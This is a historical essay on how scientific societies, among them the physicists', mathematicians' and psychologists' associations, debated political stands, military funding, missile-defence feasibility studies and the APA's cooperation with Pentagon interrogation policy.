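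Physics Today received more than sixty letters about March's proposal. Many came from people who liked the general idea but asked who would do the judging. The text did not specify a committee, define harm or provide for appeals. Some of the published letters came from physicists at Hughes Aircraft, Grumman Aerospace and the Naval Research Laboratory, who would understandably have wanted an answer before they voted.

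The amendment failed by 4,388 votes to 3,579. Casper blamed "that unfortunate phrase" about harm, and he may have been right, since the amendment would have passed if 405 opponents had switched sides. But the phrase was also the only part that might have restrained anyone. Without it, members would have been voting for physics to benefit humanity, and few physicists who designed weapons would have thought their work conflicted with that.

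Still, March's proposal won 45 per cent of the vote, compared with about 25 per cent for Schwartz's. Opinion may have shifted between the two votes, or members may have preferred a statement of values to a procedure that could commit them to positions they disliked.

### What the physicists got instead

A third petition succeeded. Also in January 1969, Brian Schwartz, a physicist at MIT, began collecting signatures for a new division of the society to discuss the relations between physics and society. The Council referred the idea to a committee, and a subcommittee under Primack recommended it. In August 1970 the Council agreed to poll the members, who approved it overwhelmingly. The Forum on Physics and Society began work in January 1972, paying for itself with dues of two dollars a year.

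Members who had voted against both amendments could accept the Forum because it did not commit them to anything. It could organise sessions, circulate a newsletter and suggest programmes, but its opinions were not the society's. Casper stressed that the Forum had not grown out of support for the Schwartz amendment and that it drew on the full range of opinion.

In practice the Forum had trouble finding speakers for both sides of an issue. In 1973 its organisers could not find anyone to defend the government's secrecy policy in public, or any member to speak for the Nixon administration's policy in Indochina. They also struggled to find a speaker against the March amendment, which 4,388 members had opposed. Evidently many physicists would vote for neutrality but not argue for it in public. A Forum audience could easily have got the wrong idea of what most physicists thought.

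The congressional fellowships were probably the Forum's most useful invention. Only three of the 535 members of Congress were scientists, and few of their staff had technical training. In the autumn of 1972 Casper organised a committee to design a scheme for physicists to spend a year working in a congressional office. The committee asked the society to fund one fellow. In April 1973 the Council approved up to $35,000 for two, and more than forty physicists applied. One of the first fellows, Benjamin Cooper, worked on legislation to deal with the petroleum shortage. The other, Richard Werthamer, helped to set up the Office of Technology Assessment, which would advise Congress on technical questions.

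In April 1974 the Forum also gave two new awards. David Inglis received the Leo Szilard Award, for using physics to benefit society, and Ralph Lapp received the Forum Award, for helping the public understand such issues. The prizes and fellowships were perhaps a modest result of seven years of argument. They addressed the reformers' complaint that the profession looked down on policy work, without requiring the society to take a position on any weapon. Havens, the executive secretary who had helped defend the Council's conduct in 1968, now wrote that with the fellowships the society "gives its blessing to this type of activity".

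### Who speaks for the society?

Meanwhile, the leadership had started to comment on legislation. In February 1974 the Council adopted guidelines that let the president respond when Congress asked for comment on a bill. The president would draft the reply, consult the Executive Committee or the Council if time allowed, and say how much support the reply had. The following month the president, Wolfgang Panofsky, wrote to Senator Abraham Ribicoff in favour of a new federal agency for energy research.

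The Forum on Physics and Society collected the reformers' reactions. Schwartz had spent years trying to make the society take positions, but he called the procedure "unwise in the extreme". He wrote that it let one person speak with the authority of the whole society, and that the letters gave no hint that other physicists might disagree. Nor did the letters mention that Panofsky directed a large laboratory. Schwartz's objection was consistent with his earlier efforts, because he had wanted the members to decide what the society said, and under this system they did not.

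Primack thought that no part of the society, including its president, should make pronouncements on public issues. He wanted it to publish technical studies and leave the politics to others, because people would trust its technical judgment less if it became identified with a political position. Casper wanted the society to answer Congress with several papers by experts who disagreed, each of whom would have to respond to the others' arguments. His model came from the missile-defence controversy. In 1970 Senate staff picked out 21 assertions from Panofsky's testimony against the system, asked the Pentagon to comment on each, and then let Panofsky reply.

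Panofsky thought the exchange in his own example had added little to his original testimony, and that the public needed well-supported conclusions as well as debates. He also doubted that Primack could separate technical studies from politics, because choosing the subject and the panel involves political judgment. As for his right to speak, he pointed out that the president spoke only as president, and that "after all the bum did get elected!"

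I think Panofsky was right about the studies but less convincing about elections. Candidates for president ran on their physics research, and the ballots did not list their policies. A member who voted for Panofsky as a physicist had not obviously chosen him to advise senators on energy. The president could still make the society speak after the 1968 vote, which had prevented the members from doing so.

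Nuclear weapons remained harder to discuss than energy. In 1980, after the American Association for the Advancement of Science had passed a resolution on nuclear arms control, the Forum on Physics and Society (1980) asked candidates for leadership of the physicists' society whether it should do the same. Robert Marshak leaned against it. He had chaired the Federation of American Scientists and wanted the Senate to approve the SALT II treaty with the Soviet Union, but he thought a resolution would set a "troublesome precedent" and that members could sign one as individuals. Malvin Ruderman would not have proposed a resolution because he could not see what it would achieve, but he expected to vote for a suitable one if somebody else proposed it. Andrew Sessler preferred that the society analyse particular weapons, an approach it soon tried.

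A physicist could strongly favour arms control and still not want the society to endorse it. The Council eventually issued a statement supporting nuclear arms control, and President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, attacked it, according to APS News' *Consciousness Raising* (2000). So at least one senior official noticed the statement, which Primack would not have predicted.

### The mathematicians let their members vote

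In January 1988 the American Mathematical Society held the sort of member vote that the physicists had decided against holding. The vote was about military money, which makes it a useful test of the old fear about funding.

The mathematicians had been somewhat more willing to print political statements from the start. During the Vietnam War, according to Peace Magazine, 400 of them bought an advertisement in the society's *Notices* to oppose "putting mathematics in the service of this cruel war". Military funding became a separate dispute in the 1980s, when civilian research money was tight and defence budgets were growing fast. At one meeting in New York, military sponsors treated a presentation of research plans as a private briefing and excluded specialists who had no grant from them.

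William Thurston, a leading geometer, was one of the eight sponsors of the motions that led to the referendum. In *Military funding in mathematics* (1987), he put the budget of a new mathematics programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at $10 million. Another million or so came from the Star Wars missile defence programme. He complained that military support was moving from basic to applied research. Leading mathematicians who defended the DARPA programme hoped that cooperating with it would eventually let them fix its faults.

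The American Mathematical Society's leaders were split over Star Wars research. In November 1986 its Science Policy Committee voted 5 to 1, with three abstentions, for a mild text saying the society would neither encourage the research nor stop members from doing it. The Executive Committee voted 3 to 2 in favor, with two abstentions, one vote short of the four the text needed. The Council then voted 17 to 12 to send the text back for revision, according to the *January 1987 Council Minutes* (1987). At the same meeting, the Council confirmed the National Security Agency, the government's code-breaking agency, as a corporate member.

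The American Mathematical Society's *April 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) record that the committee recommended opening the *Notices* to debate and holding a referendum, and that the Council agreed. The Council then had to decide whether to campaign. The Executive Committee proposed a statement that the Council opposed policy positions "not based on mathematical expertise" and therefore declined to support the Star Wars motion. The physicists had also argued from competence, and sending the statement with the ballot would have repeated what their Council did in 1968. The society's *August 1987 Council Minutes* (1987) record that the mathematicians' Council decided not to send the statement and agreed to keep other documents out of the envelope.

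It also toned down the motion on military funding, changing a complaint about "increasing militarization" to one about the "large proportion of military funding". Three more motions, on research grants, went on the same ballot. Jean Taylor, one of the original sponsors, tried to have the Council deal with those separately, but lost.

The tellers counted 7,075 ballots, seven of them invalid. The American Mathematical Society's *April 1988 Council Minutes* (1988) give these results:

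| Motion | Approve | Do not approve | Abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. The society will give no support to Star Wars | 4,034 (57%) | 2,293 (33%) | 719 (10%) |
| II. Its representatives should seek a larger non-military share of funding | 5,193 (74%) | 1,317 (19%) | 539 (8%) |
| III. Agencies should fund more individual researchers | 6,278 (89%) | 298 (4%) | 469 (7%) |
| IV. Agencies should fund a balanced proportion of basic research | 6,355 (90%) | 304 (4%) | 385 (5%) |
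| V. Agencies should invite proposals openly and use a range of expert reviewers | 6,192 (88%) | 257 (4%) | 590 (8%) |

The margin was nearly four to one on military funding and a little under two to one on Star Wars. The votes partly support Primack's 1974 prediction that scientists would agree only on "bread-and-butter" issues such as support for basic research. Voters were nearly unanimous on the motions about grants and most divided on Star Wars. Primack had also warned that taking a stand without a consensus could alienate important groups of members, and a third of the voters opposed the mathematicians' stand on Star Wars.

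Oddly, the more popular of the two controversial motions led members to resign. The members whose resignations William Browder reported to the American Mathematical Society in 1991 had objected to the motion on military funding, and most of them also belonged to the Society for Industrial and Applied Mathematics. Most members lost nothing from the ban on helping Star Wars, but the funding motion suggested that military grants, which many applied mathematicians depended on, were bad for mathematics.

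Before the vote, mathematicians had reason to fear losing Pentagon funding. Donald Hicks, a Pentagon official, had said that academics who criticised military programmes were free to speak and that he was "free not to give money". One leading mathematician, watching his colleagues vote at the January 1987 meeting, muttered that they were shooting themselves in the foot again.

The retaliation doesn't seem to have come, at least not in a form the society noticed. Neither Browder nor the executive director, William Jaco, reported that any agency had cut a grant or a budget because of the referendum. Some Pentagon programme officers apparently felt that the vote had made their jobs harder. Senior officials at the National Science Foundation were baffled. They thought the mathematicians were turning away the military's help and expecting the foundation to carry the burden alone.

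Their reports were not audits and would not have shown whether a programme officer had argued a little less hard for mathematics. A cut would also have been hard to attribute to the vote, because federal support for pure mathematics was already failing to keep up with inflation while members were voting, as Dawson reported in *Math Society Copes With Change At 100*. The known losses from the stand were some members and some goodwill.

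## Can a society influence weapons policy by judging whether a weapon would work?

A technical study suited the American Physical Society in the 1980s because it left aside the morality of a weapon, and members were deeply divided over President Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), known as Star Wars. After the Forum on Physics and Society printed a cartoon attacking the programme in July 1984, a member complained of propaganda and said he was upset enough to resign. The Forum's chair apologised.

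In March 1983, Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Much of the early hope rested on directed-energy weapons (lasers and particle beams). In principle, these could hit a missile during its boost phase, the few minutes when its engines are burning and it has not yet released its warheads and decoys.

### How the physicists made their study

The society's Council authorised a study of these weapons in November 1983. Richard DeLauer, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the idea. According to Physics Today's *APS releases report on directed-energy weapons*, he thought it could help in "coalescing scientific opinion in fulfillment of the President's aims".

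Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate from Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories, who invented the carbon dioxide laser, led the sixteen-member panel. Five members came from the Air Force's weapons laboratory, Sandia, West Point and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, so critics could not easily dismiss the panel as outsiders. Andrew Sessler, who had wanted the society to analyse particular weapons, was also a member. The panel took no federal money. The Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation gave $200,000 each, and the society paid the rest.

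The panel had access to secret data. George Pake of Xerox, who chaired a separate review committee, wrote in his letter to the Council that readers could therefore be confident that no secret information would overturn the main conclusions. But access also gave the government control over when the study came out and some control over what was in it.

The panel sent an 800-page draft to the SDI office in September 1986, believing it contained nothing secret. In December the office replied that about half of it was classified. Panel members went through the text with officials paragraph by paragraph, often replacing secret figures with published ones or their own calculations. Lawyers and classification officers at the State Department, the Energy Department and the armed services then read it. In March 1987 the panel received a cut version that it considered unacceptable, and Patel negotiated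 to restore some missing passages. The society released the report on 23 April 1987, a year later than the panel had expected when it first met. Pake told the Council that the cuts were tiny, though they prevented a detailed discussion of some ways an enemy could defeat the weapons.

### How far short the weapons fell

The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* compared each type of laser and particle beam with what it would need to do against Soviet missiles. The table includes a correction the panel made a few months later to the figures for the main chemical laser.

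| Weapon | What existed | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen or deuterium fluoride chemical laser | More than 1 megawatt | About 20 times more power |
| Atomic iodine laser | 5 kilowatts | At least 100,000 times more power |
| Excimer laser (ultraviolet pulses) | About 10 kilojoules a pulse | At least 10,000 times more energy |
| Free-electron laser | Peaks of about 1 megawatt at the relevant wavelength | An average of 1,000 megawatts, and proof that some of the physics worked |
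| Neutral particle beam | Accelerators running well below the required level | 100 times more voltage and running time |
| Electron beam | Guided over 95 metres | A range of up to 1,000 kilometres or more, and 1,000 times more average power |

Even with enough power, a laser on the ground can't fire through cloud. The panel estimated that five sites in different weather zones would be needed for at least one to be clear 99.7 per cent of the time. (This matches each site being cloudy about 31 per cent of the time, since 0.31⁵ is roughly 0.003.) The Soviet Union could also respond by adding decoys, shielding its missiles or attacking the mirrors in orbit, which the panel thought might be easier and cheaper than building the defence.

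The panel estimated that it would take ten years or more of intensive research just to make an informed decision about the weapons, and it did not expect substantial deployment before 2000. It did not conclude that the weapons were impossible. Patel told reporters that the panel had not said whether "it" would work because "we don't know what 'it' is and what 'works' means".

### The attacks on the study

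*Perspectives On The American Physical Society Directed Energy Report* (1987), a dossier compiled by the Strategic Defense Initiative Organization, the office that ran the programme, called the body of the report valuable but its conclusions "subjective and unduly pessimistic". Others were much harsher. Frederick Seitz, a former president of the society who chaired the SDI's science advisory committee, told House Republicans that the report was not worth serious consideration. He compared the society's publishing standards to the decline of German physics journals under the Nazis. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, also accused the report of bad science in *Scientists Uncover Serious Errors in Controversial Study on SDI* (Holmes, 1987).

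The critics had found one real mistake. The summary put the power of the best chemical laser at just over 200 kilowatts and said it needed to be at least a hundred times more powerful, but according to the body of the report, the laser had already exceeded a megawatt. Patel and Bloembergen blamed the security review, because the classification rules had changed during it, and they corrected the shortfall to a factor of 20. The critics suspected the error was deliberate.

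The other disagreements were mostly about assumptions. In *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study* (Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel, 1987), Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos and the panel's leaders argued over ten technical points. One was how much energy an excimer laser would need to destroy a missile. Both sides accepted that it had to deliver about 5 kilojoules per square centimetre. Canavan assumed a spot with a radius of 10 centimetres, which requires about 1.6 megajoules, or 6 after allowing for the loss of three-quarters of the beam on the way. The panel thought that a beam relayed by mirrors in space would spread over an area at least 10 to 20 times larger, which raised the requirement to 25 megajoules on the target and 100 at the laser.

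The panel had the stronger argument, because Canavan's figure took little account of the relay mirrors. But the exchange also shows that a technical verdict depends heavily on the system one imagines, and a supporter can always propose a different one.

On 24 April, the day after the report came out, the Council adopted a statement urging "no early commitment to the deployment of SDI components". The SDI office pointed out that the statement went beyond the study and that several panel members had not been consulted. One panel member, Petras Avizonis of the Air Force laboratory, told a newspaper that he had found nothing in basic science to rule the programme out. The Council said clearly that its statement was separate from the study, but publishing the two a day apart made it easy for Seitz to call the whole exercise political.

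### Did the study change the programme?

Congress noticed the study. Representative Curt Weldon and 50 colleagues asked Canavan to answer the panel's defence of its work, and a House Armed Services Committee hearing in September 1987 covered the power of free-electron lasers. It is much less clear whether the study changed any votes, because Congress had been giving the programme less than Reagan asked for since before the report existed.

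The programme began turning away from lasers before the study came out. According to Physics Today, Pake noted in his letter that the SDI office was now emphasising kinetic weapons, which destroy a missile by hitting it, and using lasers and beams mainly to tell warheads from decoys. Officials had been reading the draft for months by then, so it may have influenced them. But no document shows that it did, and their own engineers could see the same shortfalls.

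Gronlund (2023) gives scientists more credit in *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*. She argues that a surge of expert opposition, including a boycott by thousands of academics, weakened political support for SDI before President Clinton cancelled it in 1993. She also says the physicists' society found SDI "unworkable", which is stronger than anything the panel concluded. The opposition probably helped make the programme look unrealistic, but by 1993 the Soviet Union no longer existed, which was reason enough for a new president to cancel a defence against it.

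### The computer scientists and the software

The physicists' panel did not study the software that SDI would need to track thousands of objects, assign weapons to them and keep working during a nuclear attack. Doubts about that software were one of the most serious objections to SDI.

In October 1984, the Council of the Association for Computing Machinery passed a resolution warning that computer systems "can and do fail". The resolution listed military systems, air traffic control and medical equipment as cases where failure could endanger the public, and called on developers to address reliability before installing such systems. It did not mention SDI or oppose any weapon. The statement was so general that few members could object to it and no official had to answer it. Its main legacy was probably the RISKS Forum, an online digest of computer failures that Peter Neumann started for the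 association in 1985.

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility grew out of an electronic mailing list at Xerox's Palo Alto laboratory in 1981. As an independent group, it was free to be more specific. It campaigned against relying on computers to manage nuclear war, and SDI became its best-known subject. Its case became much stronger in June 1985, when David Parnas, a leading software engineer, resigned from an SDI advisory panel on computing. Parnas had worked on military software for years and did not object to defence work as such. He argued that nobody could trust SDI's software, because engineers find most serious errors only by using a system under real conditions, and the first realistic test of SDI would be a nuclear war.

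The remaining members of Parnas's panel disagreed, concluding that the software was feasible if the programme adopted a looser design, in which parts of the defence could work independently and a local failure would not disable the rest. This design answered some of his points about complexity, but it did not provide a way to test the whole system against an enemy trying to defeat it.

### Judging the experts instead of the weapon

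In an earlier missile-defence dispute, the Operations Research Society of America had instead judged the people who testified. Its members used mathematics to analyse military and business decisions. In 1969 Congress was debating Safeguard, a system to protect American missile silos. George Rathjens of MIT, an opponent, estimated that without Safeguard about a quarter of the country's Minuteman missiles would survive a Soviet first strike. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at the University of Chicago who supported the system, put the figure at about 5 per cent. The estimates differed because of assumptions such as how much blast a silo could withstand.

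Wohlstetter asked the society to investigate his opponents' professional conduct. In 1971, a committee appointed by the society's Council published its report in the society's journal, siding with him on almost every point. The committee accused Rathjens and other prominent opponents of Safeguard of using misleading or factually wrong analysis. It also published guidelines on how analysts should behave when they testify. The opponents had refused to cooperate because they rejected the society's right to judge them.

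Members disagreed about the inquiry. Supporters thought that a profession that advises on nuclear war should be able to say when its methods have been misused. Critics, some of them on the Council, objected that the society had let one side of a political fight choose which accusations it investigated. The committee had closely examined the survival calculations that Wohlstetter complained about, but not whether Safeguard would protect the silos. It could therefore be right about Rathjens's arithmetic and still mislead the public about the main question. Congress voted to shut Safeguard down in 1975, soon after it became operational.

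The episode is remembered as a warning mainly because a finding about an expert's conduct is much more personal than a finding about a weapon. Experts who expect to be investigated may decide not to testify, and those who oppose a powerful sponsor are most at risk. The physicists handled the 1987 dispute better. Physics Today published Canavan's and the panel's replies to each other, the panel corrected its mistake, and the society did not investigate anyone's conduct.

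### Later studies and the Golden Dome

The physicists returned to missile defence in 2003 with a 476-page study of boost-phase defences. Physics Today's *APS Study Points to Severe Limits on Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2003) reported the main finding that none of the systems studied could defend the United States against even early solid-fuel missiles, which burn out faster than liquid-fuel ones. This time the panel used only unclassified material and avoided commenting on policy. The Pentagon said it remained confident. Peter Zimmerman, an adviser to Senate Democrats, called the study "rock-solid" but said it came too late, because his party had lost the Senate while the panel was finishing it and could no longer hold hearings.

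Even so, the study plausibly had some influence. *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable* (Thomas, 2022) reports that Frederick Lamb, the study's co-chair, later suggested it had drawn sceptical attention to systems that the Pentagon eventually cancelled. In 2009 the defence secretary, Robert Gates, cut back the airborne laser programme and told Congress that the aircraft would need a laser 20 to 30 times more powerful. Like the physicists, he objected on technical grounds, though his own advisers and a tight budget may also explain the decision.

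A third study, in February 2022, contained errors. It drew on existing documents and contained little new analysis. That September, the society admitted that the errors had made a novel plan to shoot down North Korean missiles from drones look less effective than it was, according to The New York Times' *Physics Body Concedes Mistakes in Study of Missile Defense* (2022). The plan came from Richard Garwin and Theodore Postol, who had spent decades criticising other missile defences. The society took more than two years to publish a corrected version.

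The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) asks whether the United States could stop one North Korean missile, or ten fired in quick succession, within 15 years. The existing defence against such missiles, with 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, had hit its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999, and no test up to 2021 had included complex countermeasures. A space-based defence would need at least 400 interceptors to stop a single liquid-fuel missile and about 4,000 to stop a salvo of ten. The report also concludes that the drawbacks of the current programme outweigh its potential benefits, a kind of policy judgment that the 1987 and 2003 panels had avoided.

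The corrected report came out weeks after President Trump ordered a far larger system, now called the Golden Dome, to defend against Russia and China as well. In May 2025 Trump said it would cost $175 billion and be working before the end of his term, according to Science News' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*. The physicists had left Russian and Chinese missiles out of their study because they expected them to be much harder to stop, so their doubts apply even more strongly to the Golden Dome. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome A Scientific Assessment* relied on the study to criticise the plan.

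The society's judgement doesn't seem to have slowed the US missile defence programme. Supporters have largely stopped treating feasibility as an open question. In the AFPC's *Defense Dossier* (2025), the editors wrote that the challenge was no longer whether the United States could build a comprehensive defence but whether it would choose to. The Heritage Foundation's *Missile Defense for the 21st Century* describes the country as already building one.

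### When the argument persuades, and what happens when technology improves

The argument that a weapon will not work is most persuasive to someone deciding whether to pay for it, such as Gates, who was looking for programmes to cut. It is weaker against people who want the weapon for other reasons. As the 2025 study acknowledges, a leaky missile defence may still seem useful for deterrence or bargaining, and a finding that some warheads would get through does not answer someone who only wants to stop a few of them.

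A technical objection can also become outdated. In 2003 the physicists warned that a space-based defence would require the United States to increase its launch rate at least five- to tenfold. The country made about two dozen orbital launches that year and around 150 in 2024, so this obstacle has largely disappeared. Reassessments of earlier studies' assumptions, such as CSIS's *Boost-Phase Missile Defense* (2022), are therefore reasonable. But North Korea has also improved its missiles. It has tested a solid-fuel missile with a much shorter boost phase, which leaves interceptors on land, at sea or in the air with little or no chance of protecting the whole continental United States.

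Lasers have also become useful weapons, though for easier tasks. The Navy demonstrated one aboard the USS Ponce in November 2014 (Ellis 2015, *Directed-Energy Weapons*). It was designed for targets such as drones and small boats and had a power of about 30 kilowatts, a small fraction of what the best chemical laser had reached in 1987. Its success does not show that the physicists were wrong, because their finding concerned only defense against ballistic missiles. Readers who remembered that finding as "laser weapons don't work" would have been misled.

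Parnas's objection has lasted better than the figures for laser power because it did not depend on how good the equipment was. Even with faster computers, no one can rehearse a nuclear attack by an enemy that hides its methods. The physicists made a similar point in 2025 about missile-defence tests in which the Pentagon had chosen the launch time and used easily recognised decoys. More realistic tests could weaken this objection, but they cost $200 million to $300 million each and carry a greater risk of public failure.

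A society that objects only on technical grounds may also end up helping the sponsor. The SDI office said it would use the 1987 report as a benchmark for its progress, and it invited the society's members to help solve the problems the panel had identified. Physicists who thought the programme would restart the arms race could not have accepted, but the panel's study did not cover arms control.

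## What happens when ethics rules are written with the military?

Unlike physicists studying missile defence, the American Psychological Association, which has more than 120,000 members, could not avoid the moral question when it considered whether psychologists should help interrogate prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. In 2005 it said they could, under ethics guidelines its officials had worked out closely, and mostly in secret, with the military. It reversed its position in 2015.

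Most of the evidence comes from an investigation that the association's board commissioned in November 2014, after a book by the reporter James Risen made new allegations. Six lawyers from the firm Sidley Austin reviewed more than 50,000 documents and interviewed 148 people. Their report, Hoffman, Carter and colleagues' *Independent Review Relating to APA Ethics Guidelines, National Security Interrogations, and Torture* (2015), is usually named after its lead author, David Hoffman. The lawyers had no subpoena power or security clearances, so they learned far more about the association's conduct than about the Pentagon's. Three of the military psychologists they criticised have sued for defamation.

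After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush authorised the CIA to use "enhanced interrogation techniques", including waterboarding, painful stress positions and sleep deprivation. The Secretary of Defense approved a similar list without waterboarding. Justice Department lawyers defined torture so narrowly that physical pain counted only if it was as severe as the pain of a serious injury such as organ failure. At Guantánamo, psychologists and psychiatrists in small consultation teams advised the interrogators. Newspapers had reported much of this by mid-2005.

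### Choosing the task force

On 30 November 2004 The New York Times reported a Red Cross allegation that psychologists at Guantánamo had taken part in coercion "tantamount to torture". Within days Gerald Koocher, the association's president-elect, suggested a task force, partly to keep members from pushing a much harsher resolution through the Council of Representatives, which normally makes the association's policy.

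The staff first proposed ten people, four of whom worked for the military. The Board instead asked for nominations and received 111, about 70 per cent of them from outside the military and government. A selection committee of the president, Koocher, another Board member and the ethics director, Stephen Behnke, then chose ten members, six of whom had defence jobs or contracts.

The day before the committee met, Debra Dunivin, the lead psychologist supporting interrogations at Guantánamo, gave Behnke a letter that named five of those six. It was the only outside advice the committee had. Dunivin's husband, Russ Newman, ran the most influential department at the association's headquarters. He took part in the Board's discussion of the task force and later spoke forcefully at the task force's meeting as an observer. Several senior officials knew about this conflict of interest, but none disclosed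 it.

The most influential member was Morgan Banks, a senior psychologist at the Army's Special Operations Command. He also ran an Army programme that teaches American soldiers to withstand capture and interrogation. Banks and Dunivin had already drafted an Army policy on psychologists in interrogations. The outsiders with a vote were Jean Maria Arrigo, Nina Thomas and Michael Wessells. The tenth member, Olivia Moorehead-Slaughter, chaired the group without a vote, and Behnke wrote nearly all the messages she sent to its mailing list.

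The task force needed some military members, because few civilians knew what advising an interrogator involved. But it did not need a military majority, and the people who chose its members had plenty of other candidates.

### Three days in June

The task force met from 24 to 26 June 2005, and Behnke drafted its report during the meeting. The report concluded that psychologists could ethically advise on interrogations but must not take part in torture or in cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment. It also said they should try to keep methods "safe, legal, ethical, and effective", a phrase from Banks's draft Army policy. The report did not define torture, and the government had its own narrow definition, so the ban left open the main question of what counted as torture.

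Wessells, who worked on protecting children in war zones, wanted to take definitions from the Geneva Conventions, and Arrigo and Thomas supported him. The defence members answered that they could not accept obligations beyond US law, and Koocher, a civilian, called international law a distraction. The defence members' objection had some merit, since they were serving officers and officials. But they held a majority, so the task force was never likely to require more of psychologists than the Pentagon did.

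Wessells also wanted the report to address particular techniques. An early draft barred psychologists from advising on methods that cause psychological distress, unless there was a legitimate purpose such as preventing violence. That exception would have covered most interrogations at Guantánamo, but several defence members still objected. Banks wrote a replacement by hand that asked psychologists only to bear in mind that the prisoner might have done nothing wrong and might know nothing useful.

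The disagreement was not entirely between military and civilian psychologists. Bryce Lefever, a Navy psychologist, agreed with Wessells that the report should say when a psychologist could deliberately cause pain or distress, though he would have set very different limits. He gave up when he saw that the association's leaders would not insist on it.

The three outsiders signed the report. They later said they had felt heavy pressure from the larger group, and that Behnke had promised a casebook with specific examples. Wessells remembered a deadline of four to six months. He resigned in January 2006, when nobody had started work on the casebook. Behnke finally produced a 30-page document in 2011 and told colleagues he planned to post it "quietly, very quietly".

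Banks and Behnke's best argument for having psychologists at interrogations was that they could protect the prisoner. People with complete power over others tend to use it more and more harshly, and a psychologist can notice this and intervene. The Army already used observers this way when training soldiers for capture. Hoffman and colleagues replied that the same psychologist was also supposed to make the interrogation effective, at a time when commanders badly wanted intelligence. Someone in that position may hesitate to stop a colleague who seems to be getting answers. If safety had been the only aim, the task force could have limited psychologists to watching, but neither the Pentagon nor the association wanted that.

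Before the meeting, Arrigo had raised the more basic question of whether a professional association could enforce any ethics rules on members whose work was classified. Koocher dismissed the question on the mailing list, and the report did not answer it.

### Policy in less than a week

The task force finished on a Sunday. By the following Friday, 1 July, the Board had declared an emergency and made the report official policy, after a few short emails and no meeting. The Council was due to meet about six weeks later and could have voted on it then.

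The president, Ron Levant, told the Board that it was an emergency because psychology was "getting pretty well trashed in the media". Long-serving officials could remember very few earlier emergencies, and those had involved matters such as refinancing a loan. The Pentagon was also in a hurry. One staff member wrote that an assistant to Donald Rumsfeld, the Secretary of Defense, would be waiting by the fax machine for the report.

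The investigators found emailed votes from only eleven of the twelve Board members. Under District of Columbia law, a board that votes without meeting needs signed consent from every member, so the adoption may not have been valid. Nobody seems to have noticed at the time. Two days after the report came out, The New York Times printed a letter under Levant's name, which Behnke had drafted, praising the report's "strict ethical guidelines".

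### The psychiatrists refuse

In October 2005 Levant visited Guantánamo with Steven Sharfstein, the president of the American Psychiatric Association. Sharfstein later told Psychiatric News that they had disagreed in front of military officials. Levant thought psychologists could take part as long as nobody used torture, while Sharfstein thought it was wrong for physicians to take part at all.

In May 2006 the American Psychiatric Association's trustees declared that no psychiatrist should participate directly in interrogating a prisoner. The American Medical Association adopted a similar rule for all physicians in June. Both associations still let their members give interrogators some general training. These rules were easier to apply than the psychologists' guidelines because they prohibited direct participation however the government defined torture.

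That same June, a few days before the physicians voted, the Pentagon issued an instruction that physicians, including psychiatrists, would not ordinarily advise interrogators and could be assigned to do so only when qualified psychologists were unavailable. William Winkenwerder, the assistant secretary responsible for military health, told reporters that the psychologists' "clear support" had influenced the decision and that the psychiatrists had been less supportive.

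This is the clearest example of substitution, in which one profession refuses a task and the sponsor gives it to another. Unusually, the evidence includes a public statement from the official who signed the order. The psychologists, however, had approved the work ten months before the psychiatrists refused it. Hoffman and colleagues found that the association's leaders had known since January 2005 that the Pentagon was writing a policy, and that they wanted to keep psychiatrists from taking the lead. Competition with psychiatrists gave psychologists a reason to keep their ethics rules loose.

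Two psychologists, Banks and Dunivin, had also drafted the Army's policy on interrogation advisers, so the Pentagon might have preferred psychologists anyway. Nor did psychologists entirely replace psychiatrists, as the Army's training course for these advisers still took an occasional psychiatrist after 2006. Even so, the psychiatrists' refusal seems to have changed who advised the interrogators without leaving them short of advice. A joint refusal by both professions would have been much harder for the Pentagon to work around, but by 2006 the psychologists' leaders had already committed themselves.

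### The members object

Many psychologists objected as soon as the guidelines appeared. In August 2005 the Council asked for a review of a 2002 ethics rule that let members follow a law or military order that conflicted with the ethics code if they could not resolve the conflict. Critics called it a "Nuremberg defence". Behnke delayed any change for more than four years, and the Council had to set a deadline. In February 2010 the association amended the rule so that nobody could use it to justify violating human rights.

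In 2006 and 2007, the Council passed resolutions restricting psychologists' work in interrogations. Behnke offered to help the sponsors with their drafts and then removed wording the Pentagon would dislike, often after checking with Banks. He also secretly wrote letters of opposition for military psychologists to sign. The final versions were milder than the sponsors intended, and the association could not discipline anyone for ignoring them.

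From 2006 Behnke also taught ethics on the Army's course for interrogation advisers. Most of the fees appear to have gone to the association. His supervisor knew about the teaching, but the Board did not. The microbiologists' society had been more open about its Fort Detrick committee, which it listed in its official documents.

Some members withheld their dues in protest, and others resigned. In 2008 critics collected enough signatures to force a referendum on a resolution barring psychologists from working in places that hold people in violation of international law or the US Constitution, unless they worked directly for the prisoners or for independent human rights groups. The members approved it by 8,792 votes to 6,157, or 59 per cent, against the policy their leaders had defended. Anthropologists' leaders, by contrast, had themselves condemned a programme in 2007 that placed anthropologists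 with combat units in Iraq and Afghanistan.

The leaders still had to put the result into practice, and in February 2009 an advisory group brought the Council a plan for doing so. Banks sent military psychologists a long email, largely written by Behnke, that urged them to oppose the plan. Larry James, an Army psychologist who had served at Guantánamo and now represented military psychologists in the Council, met Behnke to prepare what James called a "battle plan of attack".

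They succeeded when the Council added "unlawful" to the resolution's title, which limited it to unlawful detention. The Pentagon had just reported to President Obama that Guantánamo complied with the Geneva Conventions, so James told his colleagues that the resolution would have no practical effect. The members had won the vote, but the new wording left the government to decide whether the rule applied to Guantánamo.

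### What the investigators meant by collusion

The Board had asked whether the association's officials colluded with the government "to support torture". Hoffman and colleagues found collusion in a more specific sense. Officials, mainly Behnke, had worked secretly with defence officials, mainly Banks, to adopt and defend ethics rules that were no stricter than the Pentagon wanted. Behnke regularly showed Banks the association's public statements before it issued them, and told him in one email that "discretion about prior review is essential".

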